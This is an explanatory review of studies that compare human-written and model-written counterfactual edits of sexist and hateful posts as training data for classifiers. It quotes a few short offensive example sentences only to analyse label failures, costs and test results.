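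The other two models follow written instructions. The researchers used a 0.8-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5, an open model, because they had limited computing power. For ChatGPT, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo at its default settings. Both models got nearly the same instructions as the crowdworkers, which were to remove as much hate speech as possible, change as little as possible, and produce something a person might plausibly say. The prompt included one wasteful edit and one better edit as examples, and it offered "extra points" for minimal changes. The printed prompt for sexist texts also gives the task as removing hate speech and doesn't mention sexism, so a model that took it literally could leave a polite stereotype unchanged.

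One of the originals was "I do not like female engineering teachers". Polyjuice changed "engineering" to "managers", which made the sentence ungrammatical and no less sexist. ChatGPT wrote "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers."

The models did not return a usable edit for every text. Polyjuice often produced nothing (its shuffle code never worked on these texts), and Flan-T5 sometimes repeated the original. Sen and colleagues dropped those cases, along with ChatGPT replies containing "As a language model", a stock phrase in its refusals. They kept every other output that differed from the original by at least one character. The table shows, for each source, how many originals had an edit.

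| Direction of edit | Originals | Human | ChatGPT | Flan-T5 | Polyjuice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist to non-sexist | 1,244 | 648 | 1,242 | 1,141 | 691 |
| Hateful to harmless | 6,503 | 6,503 | 6,409 | 6,065 | 3,277 |
| Harmless to hateful | 5,759 | 5,759 | 5,679 | 5,130 | 3,381 |

The researchers then gave every edit the opposite label from its original, without checking whether the edit had worked. They reasoned that they had prompted for a reversal, and that checking by hand would take the labour that automation was meant to save. They knew about Polyjuice's failure rate and describe the results as a conservative estimate of what model edits can do.

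### Six training sets of equal size

Sen and colleagues built six training sets for each task. One contained only original texts, and another combined originals with human edits. Three more each combined originals with edits from a different model. The sixth used edits drawn at random from all four sources.

In the training sets that included edits, edits made up half of the texts for hate speech and a quarter for sexism, because only the non-sexist half of a sexism set could include them. All the sets for a task were the same size and had equal numbers of each label, so size could not explain differences in results. If the researchers used all 1,244 sexist originals, each sexism set with edits had 2,488 texts, of which about 622 were edits.

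The mixture included more edits from the sources that had produced more. By the counts in the table, people wrote only about 17% of the edits in the sexism mixture and 29% in the hate speech mixture.

The researchers trained three kinds of classifier, five times each: RoBERTa, Flan-T5 and a support vector machine. The main results are for RoBERTa, which did best. The out-of-domain tests used three outside collections for sexism and four for hate speech, from sources such as Reddit and Gab, plus *HateCheck*. Together they contained about 30,500 texts for sexism and 69,800 for hate speech. The share of harmful texts in the outside collections ranged from 11% to 48%. This range was much wider than in the earlier studies of human edits, which used only one or two outside collections.

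### How the classifiers did

As in the earlier experiments, classifiers trained with human edits did worse in-domain than those trained on originals alone, but better on nearly every out-of-domain set. Human edits gave the highest average macro F1 across the out-of-domain sets for hate speech, and the mixture gave the highest for sexism. The researchers called ChatGPT's edits "a close second" to human edits, though the gap was larger for hate speech. Training with Flan-T5's or Polyjuice's edits gave poor results. Those edits were more useful when the classifier was a Flan-T5 model, but the same sources still gave the best results.

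The researchers also had ChatGPT label the test posts directly, using written definitions and a few examples. It often beat the trained classifiers, especially on *HateCheck*, but some of those tests were probably in its training data. It did worse than the trained classifiers on a sexism dataset released after ChatGPT's launch.

Sen and colleagues tested for significance with McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the same texts. The statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), where b is the number of texts that only the first classifier gets right and c is the number that only the second gets right. A value above 3.84 means that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. They tested three pairs of training sets in each of five runs: originals against human edits, human edits against ChatGPT's, and the mixture against ChatGPT's. Of the 30 tests, 29 were significant.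 The exception was one sexism run, where the mixture and ChatGPT's edits did not differ significantly (p = 0.19).

They did not test the mixture against human edits alone, so the finding that a mixture is best for sexism is based on average scores from five runs.

The test statistics are puzzlingly large. Each is (b − c)² / (b + c), where b and c count the texts that only one of the two classifiers got right, so it can't be larger than the gap between b and c. In one hate speech run, the statistic for human edits against ChatGPT's is about 17,745. The pool had at most 69,832 texts, so the two classifiers' accuracy would have to differ by at least 25 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's edits being a close second. The researchers may have compared which posts each classifier flagged instead of which it got right. In that case, the tests show that the classifiers flagged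 different numbers of posts, and are weaker evidence of which one was better.

### When the label does not reverse

After training, the researchers checked a sample of 600 model edits by hand, 100 from each model for each task. Two researchers labelled the edits independently, without seeing the originals, and then settled their disagreements. Their agreement before discussion was fairly high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 for sexism and 0.76 for hate speech (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

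The label had not reversed in 57% of the three models' sexism edits and 70% of their hate speech edits. ChatGPT failed much less often than the other models, in 14% of its sexism edits and 42% of its hate speech edits. With 100 edits in each sample, its true failure rates could plausibly be 9% to 22% for sexism and 33% to 52% for hate speech. Subtracting ChatGPT's failures from the totals gives Flan-T5 and Polyjuice a combined failure rate of about 79% for sexism and 84% for hate speech.

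Suppose developers have 50 hateful and 50 harmless posts and add one ChatGPT edit of each, giving it the opposite label. At a failure rate of 42%, split evenly between the two directions, 21 edits labelled harmless are still hateful and 21 labelled hateful are still harmless. The edits then include 50 hateful texts, 29 labelled hateful and 21 labelled harmless. If a classifier is trained only on the edits, 58% of the hateful texts in its training data are labelled hateful, barely better than chance. With the originals included, the figure is 79%.

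We can roughly estimate how useful the edits are by assuming that each wrong label cancels a right one. Subtracting the 42 failures from the 58 successes leaves 16. The table applies this to all the model edits. Its last column also adjusts for the share of edits in each set, which was a quarter for sexism and half for hate speech.

| Edits | Failed | Right minus wrong labels per 100 edits | Wrong labels as a share of the training set |
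|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, sexism | 14% | 72 | 4% |
| ChatGPT, hate speech | 42% | 16 | 21% |
| Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, sexism | 79% | −57 | 20% |
| Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, hate speech | 84% | −68 | 42% |

By this count, most edits from Flan-T5 and Polyjuice taught the classifier the opposite of what the researchers intended, so their poor results are unsurprising.

The count also helps explain how edits with so many wrong labels could be useful at all. Even a failed edit has the opposite label to its original, so if it keeps the group's name, it still weakens the spurious correlation between the name and the label, though it also damages the core feature's correlation with the label.

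The damage from wrong labels depends on how much of the training data the edits make up. The film review edits that Dixit and colleagues made with GPT-3 failed about as often as ChatGPT's edits but still improved the classifier. However, they were only a small part of the training data, while in the hate speech sets with ChatGPT's edits, about a fifth of all the texts had wrong labels.

ChatGPT sometimes failed because it refused to turn a harmless text into a hateful one, though the same prompt worked on other texts. Many refusals did not contain the phrase that the researchers searched for, and so stayed in the data with the label "hateful". In one, ChatGPT declines to write hate speech and calls for "respect and kindness". Few people post anything like this on social media, so a classifier might learn to label these texts as hateful without making many more errors on other texts. It would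 be worse if the classifier learned to treat condemnations of hate as hateful. *HateCheck* tests for this error, and real classifiers already make it.

The sexism mixture fits this account less well. If its model-written edits failed at the rates found in the hand check, and its human edits were all correct, about 43% of its edits had wrong labels, compared with 14% for ChatGPT's edits alone. Yet the classifiers trained on the mixture did better, so label noise can't be the only thing that matters, at least when edits are only a quarter of the data.

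One possible explanation is writing style. All the edits in the sexism sets had the non-sexist label, so any habit of the editor would predict that label. ChatGPT often added phrases such as "regardless of gender" and tidied the language of tweets. A classifier could learn to recognise ChatGPT's prose, which would not help it classify posts that people wrote. Mixing four sources makes each one's habits less predictive of the label. Sen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the extra variety of edits could have helped in other ways.

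### How much each source changed

Sen and colleagues measured the size of an edit by its edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of words or other tokens needed to turn the original into the edit. They measured similarity of meaning with SBERT, a model that represents each text as a vector, or list of numbers. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and lower if they diverge.

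| Source | Edit distance, sexism | Edit distance, hate speech | Similarity, sexism | Similarity, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Human | 2.4 | 6.7 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The researchers conclude that Flan-T5 and Polyjuice changed too little, ChatGPT changed too much, and people struck the best balance. The hate speech numbers are consistent with this. For sexism, however, people changed slightly fewer words than Flan-T5 did, and almost all of their edits worked. Success there depended on which words they changed. Flan-T5 turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which swaps one stereotype for another. An equally small human edit removed the sexism by changing "a Woman's role" to "a coworker's role". The similarity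 scores support this explanation, since the human edits moved further from the original meaning than Flan-T5's did, with about as many changed words.

ChatGPT's large edits are harder to judge. Its refusals probably inflate its edit distance, because a refusal can replace a six-word post with several sentences. Longer rewrites also change the tone, length and grammar, and the classifier can use those differences too. But Howard et al. and Dixit et al. got better results on film reviews with looser edits than with minimal ones, so size alone doesn't make an edit bad.

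Like people, ChatGPT usually removed the gendered word from a sexist text. For example, it turned a claim that women will make more progress by being patient into the same claim about "individuals". This reverses the label, but it leaves "women" in the sexist text and removes it from the harmless one. For hate speech, ChatGPT removed identity terms more often than people did. In Sen and colleagues' 2022 study of human edits, edits that removed these terms produced the most false alarms on *HateCheck*. The 2023 experiments compare the sources by macro F1, so they do little to show whether ChatGPT's edits make this problem worse.

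### Pointwise V-information

To find out which edits are useful for training, Sen and colleagues scored each edit by how much its text helps a classifier predict its label. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) introduced this score, called pointwise V-information (PVI). V stands for a family of models, such as all the classifiers that training RoBERTa could produce, and V-information counts only the information that those models can use. For example, an encrypted post in principle contains the same information about its label as the original, but RoBERTa can't use it.

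To compute it, researchers train two classifiers. The first, g′, learns from texts and labels in the usual way. The second, g, learns from the same labels, but with an empty string in place of every text, so it can learn only how common each label is. The score for a text x with label y is

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

g[∅](y) is the probability g gives to label y with no text as input, and g′[x](y) is the probability g′ gives to y with text x as input. When the two labels are equally common in the training texts, g[∅](y) is 0.5 and the first term is 1 bit. If g′ gives y a probability of 0.9, the score is 1 + log₂ 0.9, or 0.85. At 0.5, the score is 0, and at 0.1, it is −2.32. The average score over a dataset estimates its V-information.

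A negative score means that the classifier gave the label a lower probability with the text than without it. This usually happens because the text is hard to classify or its label is wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring examples in a collection of sentences labelled for grammar had the wrong label.

The same was true of the edits. Flan-T5's sentence about men and risk was wrongly labelled "non-sexist". It scored −1.91, which means that the classifier gave that label a probability of about 13%. Four of the five lowest-scoring hate speech edits were refusals by ChatGPT. The lowest scored −4.38, so the classifier gave the label "hateful" a probability of about 2%. Low scores could therefore help developers find failed edits, though they can't replace a person's judgement. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed the score for texts that the classifier hasn't seen.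 Sen and colleagues used it on training texts, so they stopped training after two passes through the data to give the classifier less chance to memorise wrong labels.

They also scored the out-of-domain test posts with a classifier trained on originals alone and another trained with the mixture of edits. With the edits, the average rose from −0.05 to 0.10 bits for sexism and from −0.19 to 0.17 bits for hate speech. The classifier trained on originals alone therefore predicted the labels slightly worse, on average, than the label frequencies in its training data would have. The one trained with edits did better than those frequencies, but its averages were still far below the roughly 1 bit that a perfect classifier would get on balanced data.

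### What the regression found

Next, Sen and colleagues fitted two linear regressions, one to 498 sexism edits and one to 4,606 hate speech edits, to relate an edit's PVI to its source, its size, its similarity to the original and the kinds of word it changed. These properties explained about 47% of the variation in PVI for sexism and 29% for hate speech. A positive coefficient means edits with that property were easier for the classifier to learn, with the other properties held constant. Each model's coefficient compares its edits with human edits.

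| Property of the edit | Sexism | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Written by ChatGPT | 0.018 (not significant) | 0.060 |
| Written by Flan-T5 | −0.287 | −0.102 |
| Written by Polyjuice | −0.295 | −0.127 |
| More similar to the original | −0.074 | −0.008 (weak evidence) |
| Larger edit distance | −0.051 (weak evidence) | 0.012 |
| Adds a gendered word | −0.248 | – |
| Removes a gendered word | 0.139 | – |
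| Adds an identity term to a hateful edit | – | 0.099 |

The coefficients are probably not in bits. The hate speech regression has an intercept of 1.739, but the highest score of any edit is about 1.01, so the researchers must have rescaled the scores first. The signs and relative sizes of the coefficients are still informative.

Edits by Flan-T5 and Polyjuice were the hardest to learn, as one would expect if most had wrong labels. Sexism edits that added a gendered word were also hard to learn. Many of them replaced one gendered word with another and left the sexism in place. Edits that removed a gendered word were easy to learn because the resulting text no longer had anything to do with sexism.

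More worryingly, the coefficient for identity terms indicates that hateful edits were easier to learn when they added such a term. The researchers suggest that adding a group's name is a common way to make a harmless text hateful, so the edits strengthen the link between the name and the label. Counterfactual examples were supposed to weaken that spurious link.

### Why easy examples may teach little

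ChatGPT's hate speech edits were easier to learn than the human ones, but worked less well as training data. This may be partly because a classifier soon learns almost nothing more from easy examples. With the usual training method, the adjustment to the classifier's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gives to the correct label. The adjustment is therefore 40 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.6.

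The examples suggest another reason. ChatGPT wrote the five easiest hate speech edits, and all five contain the word "filthy". In one, it turned a remark that a neighbour comes from Africa into an insult. A classifier can get these right by detecting "filthy", which won't help it with the indirect or sarcastic hostility in real posts. The edits changed the text a lot, but in the same way each time, so the set gained little diversity. Gardner and colleagues had warned that an editor's habits can create new spurious features, and this looks like an example.

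One of the five also has the wrong label. ChatGPT changed a complaint that the coronavirus is a cancer on the world into one that it is a filthy disease. Neither sentence attacks a group of people, but the edit is labelled "hateful", and the classifier gave that label a probability close to 1. A high PVI therefore doesn't prove that a label is right. In an older hate speech collection, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 potentially offensive words held most of the information that BERT could use, so a text can score well because it contains one of a few telltale words.

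Sen and colleagues suggest that human edits work better because they are of medium difficulty, which earlier research had linked to better results on out-of-domain data. But they did not train separate classifiers on easy and medium-difficulty edits. ChatGPT's hate speech edits also had many more wrong labels than the human ones, which may explain most of the difference in performance.

### Better writing or better checking?

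Sen and colleagues conclude that people make better edits than current models and that these models can't produce counterfactual examples without human checking. The second conclusion is well supported for the three models they tested. The first is harder to establish from the classifiers' scores, because the human edits were checked before training and the model edits were not. Samory and colleagues had other workers judge each human edit and threw out the ones that were still sexist. Vidgen and colleagues had a second annotator read each edit and sent disputed ones to an expert. A gap in the scores could therefore come from the writing, the checking or both. Separating the two would require training classifiers on human edits before checking and on ChatGPT's edits after checking.

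The failure rates are a more direct measure of the writing. Before checking, 2.3% of Samory's human edits were still sexist, compared with 14% of ChatGPT's. Different people judged the two sets, but the gap is large.

For hate speech, the records of the human project give only an upper limit on the failure rate. Vidgen and colleagues sent 760 texts to experts in their second round and 981 in their third, and each round had about 5,000 edits. Even if all of those texts had been edits with the wrong label, the failure rates would have been about 15% and 20%, compared with 42% for ChatGPT. The true human rates were probably much lower, because the experts also reviewed original texts, and annotators could object to an edit for being unrealistic. A single reader may have missed some failures, but probably not enough to close the gap. So people did write better edits than GPT-3.5, at least in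 that more of their edits reversed the label. It is still unknown how much of the difference between the classifiers this explains.

For sexism, ChatGPT only had to remove something offensive, but for hate speech it also had to write hateful texts, which OpenAI had trained it to avoid. Sen and colleagues don't give separate failure rates for removing and adding hate. If ChatGPT failed in 14% of the edits that removed hate, the same rate as for sexism, it would have had to fail in about 70% of the edits that added hate to reach 42% overall. If this guess is close, ChatGPT was fairly reliable at making texts harmless, and most of the label noise came from edits meant to add hate.

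The human editors had other advantages. Vidgen's trained annotators could vary their changes from one edit to the next, whereas ChatGPT was given one post at a time, without its earlier edits, so it could not check for repeated words such as "filthy", which it used in many of them. The researchers did not try to improve the prompt, and they point out that there was no established measure of a good counterfactual example to guide them. They used GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, although GPT-4 was already available at a higher price. Later papers report different results. *Inclusive Counterfactual Generation* found that hate speech classifiers trained on model-written edits could outperform those trained on human ones, while *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* found that models write fluent edits but still struggle to keep the changes small.

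ChatGPT's main advantage was its price. Sen and colleagues paid $162.22 for three edits of each of about 13,500 originals and for ChatGPT's labels on more than 100,000 test posts. Each edit therefore cost less than half a cent, while Samory and colleagues paid their workers 20 cents per edit.

However, checking an edit costs more than writing one. Samory and colleagues paid 6 cents for each judgement, and five workers judged each original. If five workers also judged each edit, checking it cost 30 cents, 1.5 times as much as writing it. At those prices, 100 correct human edits cost about $51 to write and check. To get 100 correct sexism edits from ChatGPT, developers would have to check about 116, for about $35. At ChatGPT's failure rate for hate speech, they would have to check about 172, for about $52, and would save nothing.

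## Studies with other prompts and newer models

Sen and colleagues found that human edits made better training data than ChatGPT's, and that 42% of ChatGPT's hate speech edits failed to reverse the label. Later researchers changed the instructions, the model, the direction of the edits and how they checked them. GPT-4 reversed labels much more reliably than GPT-3.5, but the effects on classifiers were mixed and depended heavily on the test set. Nobody appears to have compared human edits of harmful text with edits by a model from 2025 or 2026.

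### Edits that only remove hate

Arjumand Younus, Atif Qureshi and Simon Caton reached the opposite conclusion in *Inclusive Counterfactual Generation* (July 2024), reporting that classifiers trained on model-written edits can outperform those trained on human ones. Younus describes the design in *AI and Content Moderation for Online Hate Speech*. The team used ChatGPT and Polyjuice, two of the three models in the 2023 comparison, but only to turn hateful posts into harmless ones. They let ChatGPT rewrite posts freely instead of keeping its changes small. They then added the harmless versions to the original data and trained several well-known kinds of classifier. Training on a mix of the two models' edits gave better results than training on human edits.

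Using ChatGPT only to remove hate avoids the edits it most often gets wrong. If it fails about as often at removing hate as it did at removing sexism in 2023, dropping edits in the other direction would cut the share of wrong labels from 42% to 14%, even with the same model and prompt wording. The 2023 sexism experiment also used edits in only one direction, and a mixture of sources did best there too, although that mixture included human edits. The two studies therefore conflict less than their main findings suggest.

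Younus and colleagues object that human edits often leave some of the offence in place. That is true of edits that only replace the targeted group, but these are correctly labelled if the classifier is meant to detect hate speech, and they teach it to distinguish hate speech from other abuse, which polite rewrites don't. However, a classifier that has learned this distinction will lose points on a test set that counts all abuse as hateful.

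Younus gives no scores, refers to the tests only as "standard hate speech datasets", and doesn't identify the human edits. Readers therefore can't tell whether the human baseline and tests match those of 2023, or whether the definition of hate speech affected the result. This makes the result weak evidence against the earlier finding.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the same prompt

A larger study from 2024 makes it easier to separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt. In *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, Van Bach Nguyen and colleagues had six models edit film reviews, inference pairs and hate speech. The hate speech and its human edits came from Vidgen and colleagues, as in the 2023 comparison. The prompt for each text included the most similar human-edited example and instructions to list the words responsible for the label, choose replacements, and then put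 them into the text.

Two of the models, both versions of Meta's Llama 2, refused to edit hate speech at all. The others often replied in the wrong format, which the researchers counted as a failure. The table shows the hate speech results. "Labels reversed" is the share of edits to which a classifier from Vidgen and colleagues' project gave the intended label. "Edit size" is the edit distance divided by the length of the original. The last two columns show how accurate a classifier was after training on the originals plus each set of edits.

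| Editor | Usable replies | Labels reversed | Edit size | Accuracy, edited test posts | Accuracy, original test posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (originals only) | – | – | – | 83.3% | 70.3% |
| People | – | 87% | 0.31 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 54% | 0.16 | 81.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 77% | 0.49 | 86.0% | 69.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 67% | 0.69 | 84.3% | 69.9% |
| Mistral 56B | 81% | 70% | 0.56 | 82.9% | 68.6% |

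The classifier also makes mistakes. It rejected 13% of the human edits, although Vidgen and colleagues had found only 18 failures among about 15,000. Suppose all the human edits worked and the classifier is wrong about 13% of any set of edits. If a share t of a model's edits really reversed the label, the classifier would confirm 0.87t + 0.13(1 − t) of them. Setting this equal to the share it confirmed for each model gives a true reversal rate of about 55% for GPT-3.5 and 85% for GPT-4.

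The estimate for GPT-3.5 is close to the 58% that Sen and colleagues found by hand with a quite different prompt. This suggests that the worked example and the three steps probably did little to improve reliability, while moving to GPT-4 cut the failure rate by about two thirds. The prompt may have affected the size of the edits more. In 2023, GPT-3.5 made much larger changes than people did, but its changes here were much smaller. Refusals may explain part of this difference, because they inflated the 2023 figure and the format check would have removed them here.

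The reversal rates evidently exclude unusable replies. Out of 100 posts, GPT-4 would produce about 76 usable edits, of which the classifier would confirm 58. Mistral 56B would produce 57 confirmed edits and GPT-3.5 would produce 34.

Film reviews were much easier to edit than hate speech. GPT-4 reversed the sentiment of 94% of them by the same kind of measure, compared with 86% for crowdworkers, and classifiers trained on model edits came within about three points of the one trained on human edits. A model's success with film reviews therefore doesn't show how well it edits hate speech.

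### Why GPT-4's edits helped so little

Adding GPT-4's edits to the training data raised accuracy on the edited test posts by less than three points, which is within the variation between training runs. Human edits raised it by 11 points. GPT-4's remaining failures can explain only part of that gap. People also wrote the edits in the test, so training on human edits gave a classifier examples of the same kinds of change. Nguyen and colleagues did not test on hate speech from other sources, where the 2023 comparison tested for a benefit.

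More surprisingly, human edits raised accuracy on original posts from 70% to 94%, whereas in earlier experiments they usually lowered scores on original texts a little. Learning from reversed labels is unlikely to produce such a large gain. Some of the human edits may have closely resembled posts in the test set. Whatever the cause, this experiment probably exaggerates the advantage of human edits.

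Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that smaller edits make better training data. For hate speech, they report a correlation of 0.60 between accuracy and closeness to the original, based on five sources of edits. The table doesn't support a firm conclusion, because the rank correlation is 0.60 for accuracy on original posts but −0.10 for accuracy on edited posts. GPT-3.5 made the smallest edits, and the classifier trained on them did worst on the edited posts, probably because so many of the edits had failed.

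### Asking a model to check the edits

GPT-4 did not check labels reliably enough for developers to use it to discard failed edits. Nguyen and colleagues had it rate how well each edit fit its new label, on a scale from 1 to 4. For hate speech, it gave its own edits an average of 3.65 and the human edits 3.04, while the classifier ranked the human edits higher. Developers who relied on GPT-4's ratings would discard many good human edits.

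The researchers looked at 14 film reviews for which GPT-4 had rated its own edit above an expert's on every measure, and they disagreed with its ratings on 12. GPT-4 had made unnecessary changes and removed references to torture and sex. The researchers suspect that safety training led it to prefer harmless texts, although the rating instructions included nothing about safety. A model with that preference would be a poor judge of hate speech edits, because half of the correct ones are supposed to be hateful.

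Models also sometimes approve wrong labels. When the researchers attached wrong labels to human-edited inference pairs, GPT-3.5 accepted about 95% of them and GPT-4 about 41%. On film reviews, GPT-4 accepted only 1%. GPT-3.5 did better on inference pairs when it had to choose a label instead of approving one, so it makes sense to hide the intended label from the checker. The researchers did not run the wrong-label test on hate speech.

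*iFlip* (2026) has a model revise its edit repeatedly in response to feedback. On news articles, where the aim is to change the topic label, the reversal rate was about 2.6 times that of earlier prompting methods, though the edits were somewhat larger. The method might also work on hate speech, but a model that refuses to write a hateful post may refuse again when told that its first attempt was not hateful.

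### GPT-4o-mini against human edits of sexist texts

In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the closest newer comparison with human edits. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, edit Samory and colleagues' sexism data. To help it choose which words to change, they first deleted one class of word at a time, such as all the verbs, and measured how far a classifier's accuracy fell. The prompt then listed the words in each text from the classes whose deletion lowered accuracy most. GPT-4o-mini edited texts from sexist to non-sexist and the reverse, and nobody checked the labels.

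The researchers also changed how the classifier learned. For each original x, they made a copy x⁺ with some unimportant words masked, and they used the model's edit as x⁻. In addition to the usual training, they penalised the classifier by

max(0, d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + m)

where d is the distance between the classifier's internal representations of two texts and m is a fixed margin. The penalty disappears once the edit is farther from the original than the masked copy is, by at least m. The classifier trained on human edits learned in the ordinary way.

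| Training data | Original test texts | Edited test texts | Outside collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 92.7% | 49.2% | 81.0% |
| With human edits | 91.8% | 91.8% | 83.1% |
| With GPT-4o-mini's edits and the extra penalty | 93.1% | 88.5% | 83.4% |

The edited test had only 262 texts, so the human edits' lead there amounts to about nine texts. On the outside collection, human and model edits performed almost equally. Model edits did much better here than in the 2024 hate speech results, and sexism was also the easier task for ChatGPT in 2023.

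The training method may account for some of these results. Bae and colleagues tested the effects of the edits and the training method separately for inference pairs, using edits that they attribute to GPT-3.5. With ordinary training, those edits gave 68.8% accuracy on outside data, compared with 71.6% for human edits. Adding the masked copies and the extra penalty raised the accuracy with model edits to 74.5%. On film reviews, model edits with ordinary training did slightly better than human edits on outside data (89.6% and 88.9%). The researchers did not separate the two effects for sexism, so it is unclear how well GPT-4o-mini's edits would have done there with ordinary training.

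### Adding hate to harmless comments

*Enhancing Hate Speech Classifiers through a Gradient-assisted Energy-based Counterfactual Text Generation Strategy* (Supranes, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covers only the harder direction, from harmless to hateful. The researchers asked Flan-T5-Large to write hateful versions of 300 harmless Reddit comments. With five examples in the prompt, the model mostly returned the comments with trivial changes. A classifier labeled 11% of the results abusive and only 3% hateful.

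Their own method, GENES, adds a search over many versions of a comment proposed by Flan-T5. Each version gets the score p^β₁ · s^β₂, where p is a classifier's probability that the text has the intended label and s measures its similarity to the original. With both exponents set to 10, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the score by about six. The search favours versions with higher scores and rejects those below a minimum similarity. While Flan-T5 is writing, GENES also adjusts the model's internal state to steer it towards text that the classifier would give the intended label.

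With GENES, the classifier judged 50% of the edits abusive and 35% hateful. But the method searches for text that such a classifier will accept, so these figures are weak evidence that the edits worked. GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, found possible toxicity in only 26% of the edits. The researchers also read the edits and found that many just inserted an insult to the reader and attacked no protected group, so they are not hate speech under the definition that *HateCheck* uses.

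Supranes and colleagues then trained classifiers on 1,000 hateful and 4,000 harmless comments, adding 800 synthetic hateful examples from one source at a time. They used a classifier to remove edits that did not look hateful enough. They tested the trained classifiers on in-domain comments from the same collection, CADD, and on two outside sets from Twitter. Each outside set had 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless posts, so the false positive rates below can be calculated from the reported precision and recall.

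| Added examples | Macro F1, CADD | Macro F1, AbuseEval | False positive rate, AbuseEval | Macro F1, LatentHate | False positive rate, LatentHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.829 | 0.696 | 12% | 0.681 | 39% |
| Edits by GPT-4o-mini | 0.826 | 0.739 | 33% | 0.633 | 53% |
| Edits by Flan-T5, prompt only | 0.812 | 0.729 | 29% | 0.585 | 66% |
| Edits by Flan-T5 with GENES | 0.830 | 0.750 | 23% | 0.578 | 70% |

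The same edits helped on one outside set, AbuseEval, but hurt on the other, LatentHate. The researchers attribute this partly to how each set defines harm. AbuseEval contains many general insults and political jibes, which resemble the edits. LatentHate counts only attacks on social groups as harmful, so a classifier that has learned to flag any insult raises many false alarms. When the researchers guided GENES with a classifier trained on LatentHate, macro F1 on that set rose to 0.654, which was higher than with GPT-4o-mini's edits but lower than with no added edits.

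False positives increased even on AbuseEval, where macro F1 improved. Part of the increase may be unrelated to the quality of the edits, because adding 800 hateful examples raised the hateful share of the training data from 20% to 31%, which by itself makes a classifier more likely to flag posts. The researchers did not train a classifier with 800 extra human-written hateful comments or with human edits, so the experiment can't show whether either would have worked better.

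### Evidence on current models

*ToxiGAN* (2026) found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 still tended to refuse to write openly toxic text, even with prompts designed to elicit it. Training data from GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did not consistently work better than data from simpler methods, such as translating a post into another language and back. The data were new toxic examples in general, rather than counterfactuals specifically, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

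Researchers have used newer models mainly as classifiers. *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, from November 2026, tested four models, including DeepSeek Flash and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, on 600 pairs of *HateCheck* cases in which a small change reverses the label. The models had to label the cases and explain their answers, but did not write any edits.

GPT-4o-mini therefore seems to be the newest model whose edits of harmful text researchers have compared directly with human ones. Current models are far more capable and would probably make fewer mistakes when removing hate from a post. They won't necessarily be better at adding hate, because a model capable of the task can still refuse to do it.

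## Training on model paraphrases of 30,000 social media posts

A paraphrase should keep the original post's label, so the model never has to turn a harmless post into a hateful one, which is probably where ChatGPT's edits failed most often. In *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) had three open models paraphrase a large collection of posts and trained classifiers on the results. The classifiers did worse in-domain but much better on two out-of-domain tests, even though many of the hateful posts were no longer hateful after paraphrasing. Some of the improvement probably came from the classifiers flagging more texts of any kind.

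### The paraphrases and the tests

The originals came from the Measuring Hate Speech collection, which contains posts from Twitter, YouTube and Reddit. Several people had rated each post 0 (not hateful), 1 (unclear) or 2 (hateful), and Casula and colleagues counted it as hateful if its average rating was above 1. Of the 35,242 posts, 26% were hateful. The researchers used 30,132 for training and 3,524 for testing.

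The three models, all from 2023, were Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with 7 billion parameters, and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B and larger Mixtral 8x7B. The researchers gave each model a one-line instruction to paraphrase the post, without mentioning hate speech. They expected this to cause fewer refusals than asking for new hateful posts. They dropped badly formatted replies and near copies, which left between 28,289 and 29,351 paraphrases per model, and gave each paraphrase the same label as the original post.

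They then trained RoBERTa five times on each set of data. The two out-of-domain tests were *HateCheck* and 3,057 tweets about Black Lives Matter, Covid-19 and the 2020 US election from the Multi-Domain Agreement collection. The tweets are labelled by whether they are offensive, a broader category than hateful.

The table gives macro F1. "Filtered" means that the researchers applied classifier filtering to the paraphrases.

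| Training data | Hateful share | In-domain | Offensive tweets | *HateCheck* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 26% | 0.811 | 0.507 | 0.386 |
| Llama 2 paraphrases | 26% | 0.769 | 0.675 | 0.603 |
| Mistral paraphrases | 26% | 0.772 | 0.684 | 0.665 |
| Mixtral paraphrases | 26% | 0.754 | 0.687 | 0.665 |
| Mixtral paraphrases, filtered | 3% | 0.802 | 0.525 | 0.364 |
| Originals and Mixtral paraphrases | 26% | 0.811 | 0.593 | 0.619 |
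| Originals and filtered Mixtral paraphrases | about 16% | 0.813 | 0.527 | 0.455 |

Training on Mixtral's paraphrases alone lowered macro F1 by 0.057 in-domain but raised it by 0.180 on the tweets and 0.279 on *HateCheck*. The pattern was the same for all three paraphrasing models and for two smaller classifiers. Adding the paraphrases to the originals was safer, because it did not lower in-domain F1 and kept most of the gain on *HateCheck*, though only about half of the gain on the tweets.

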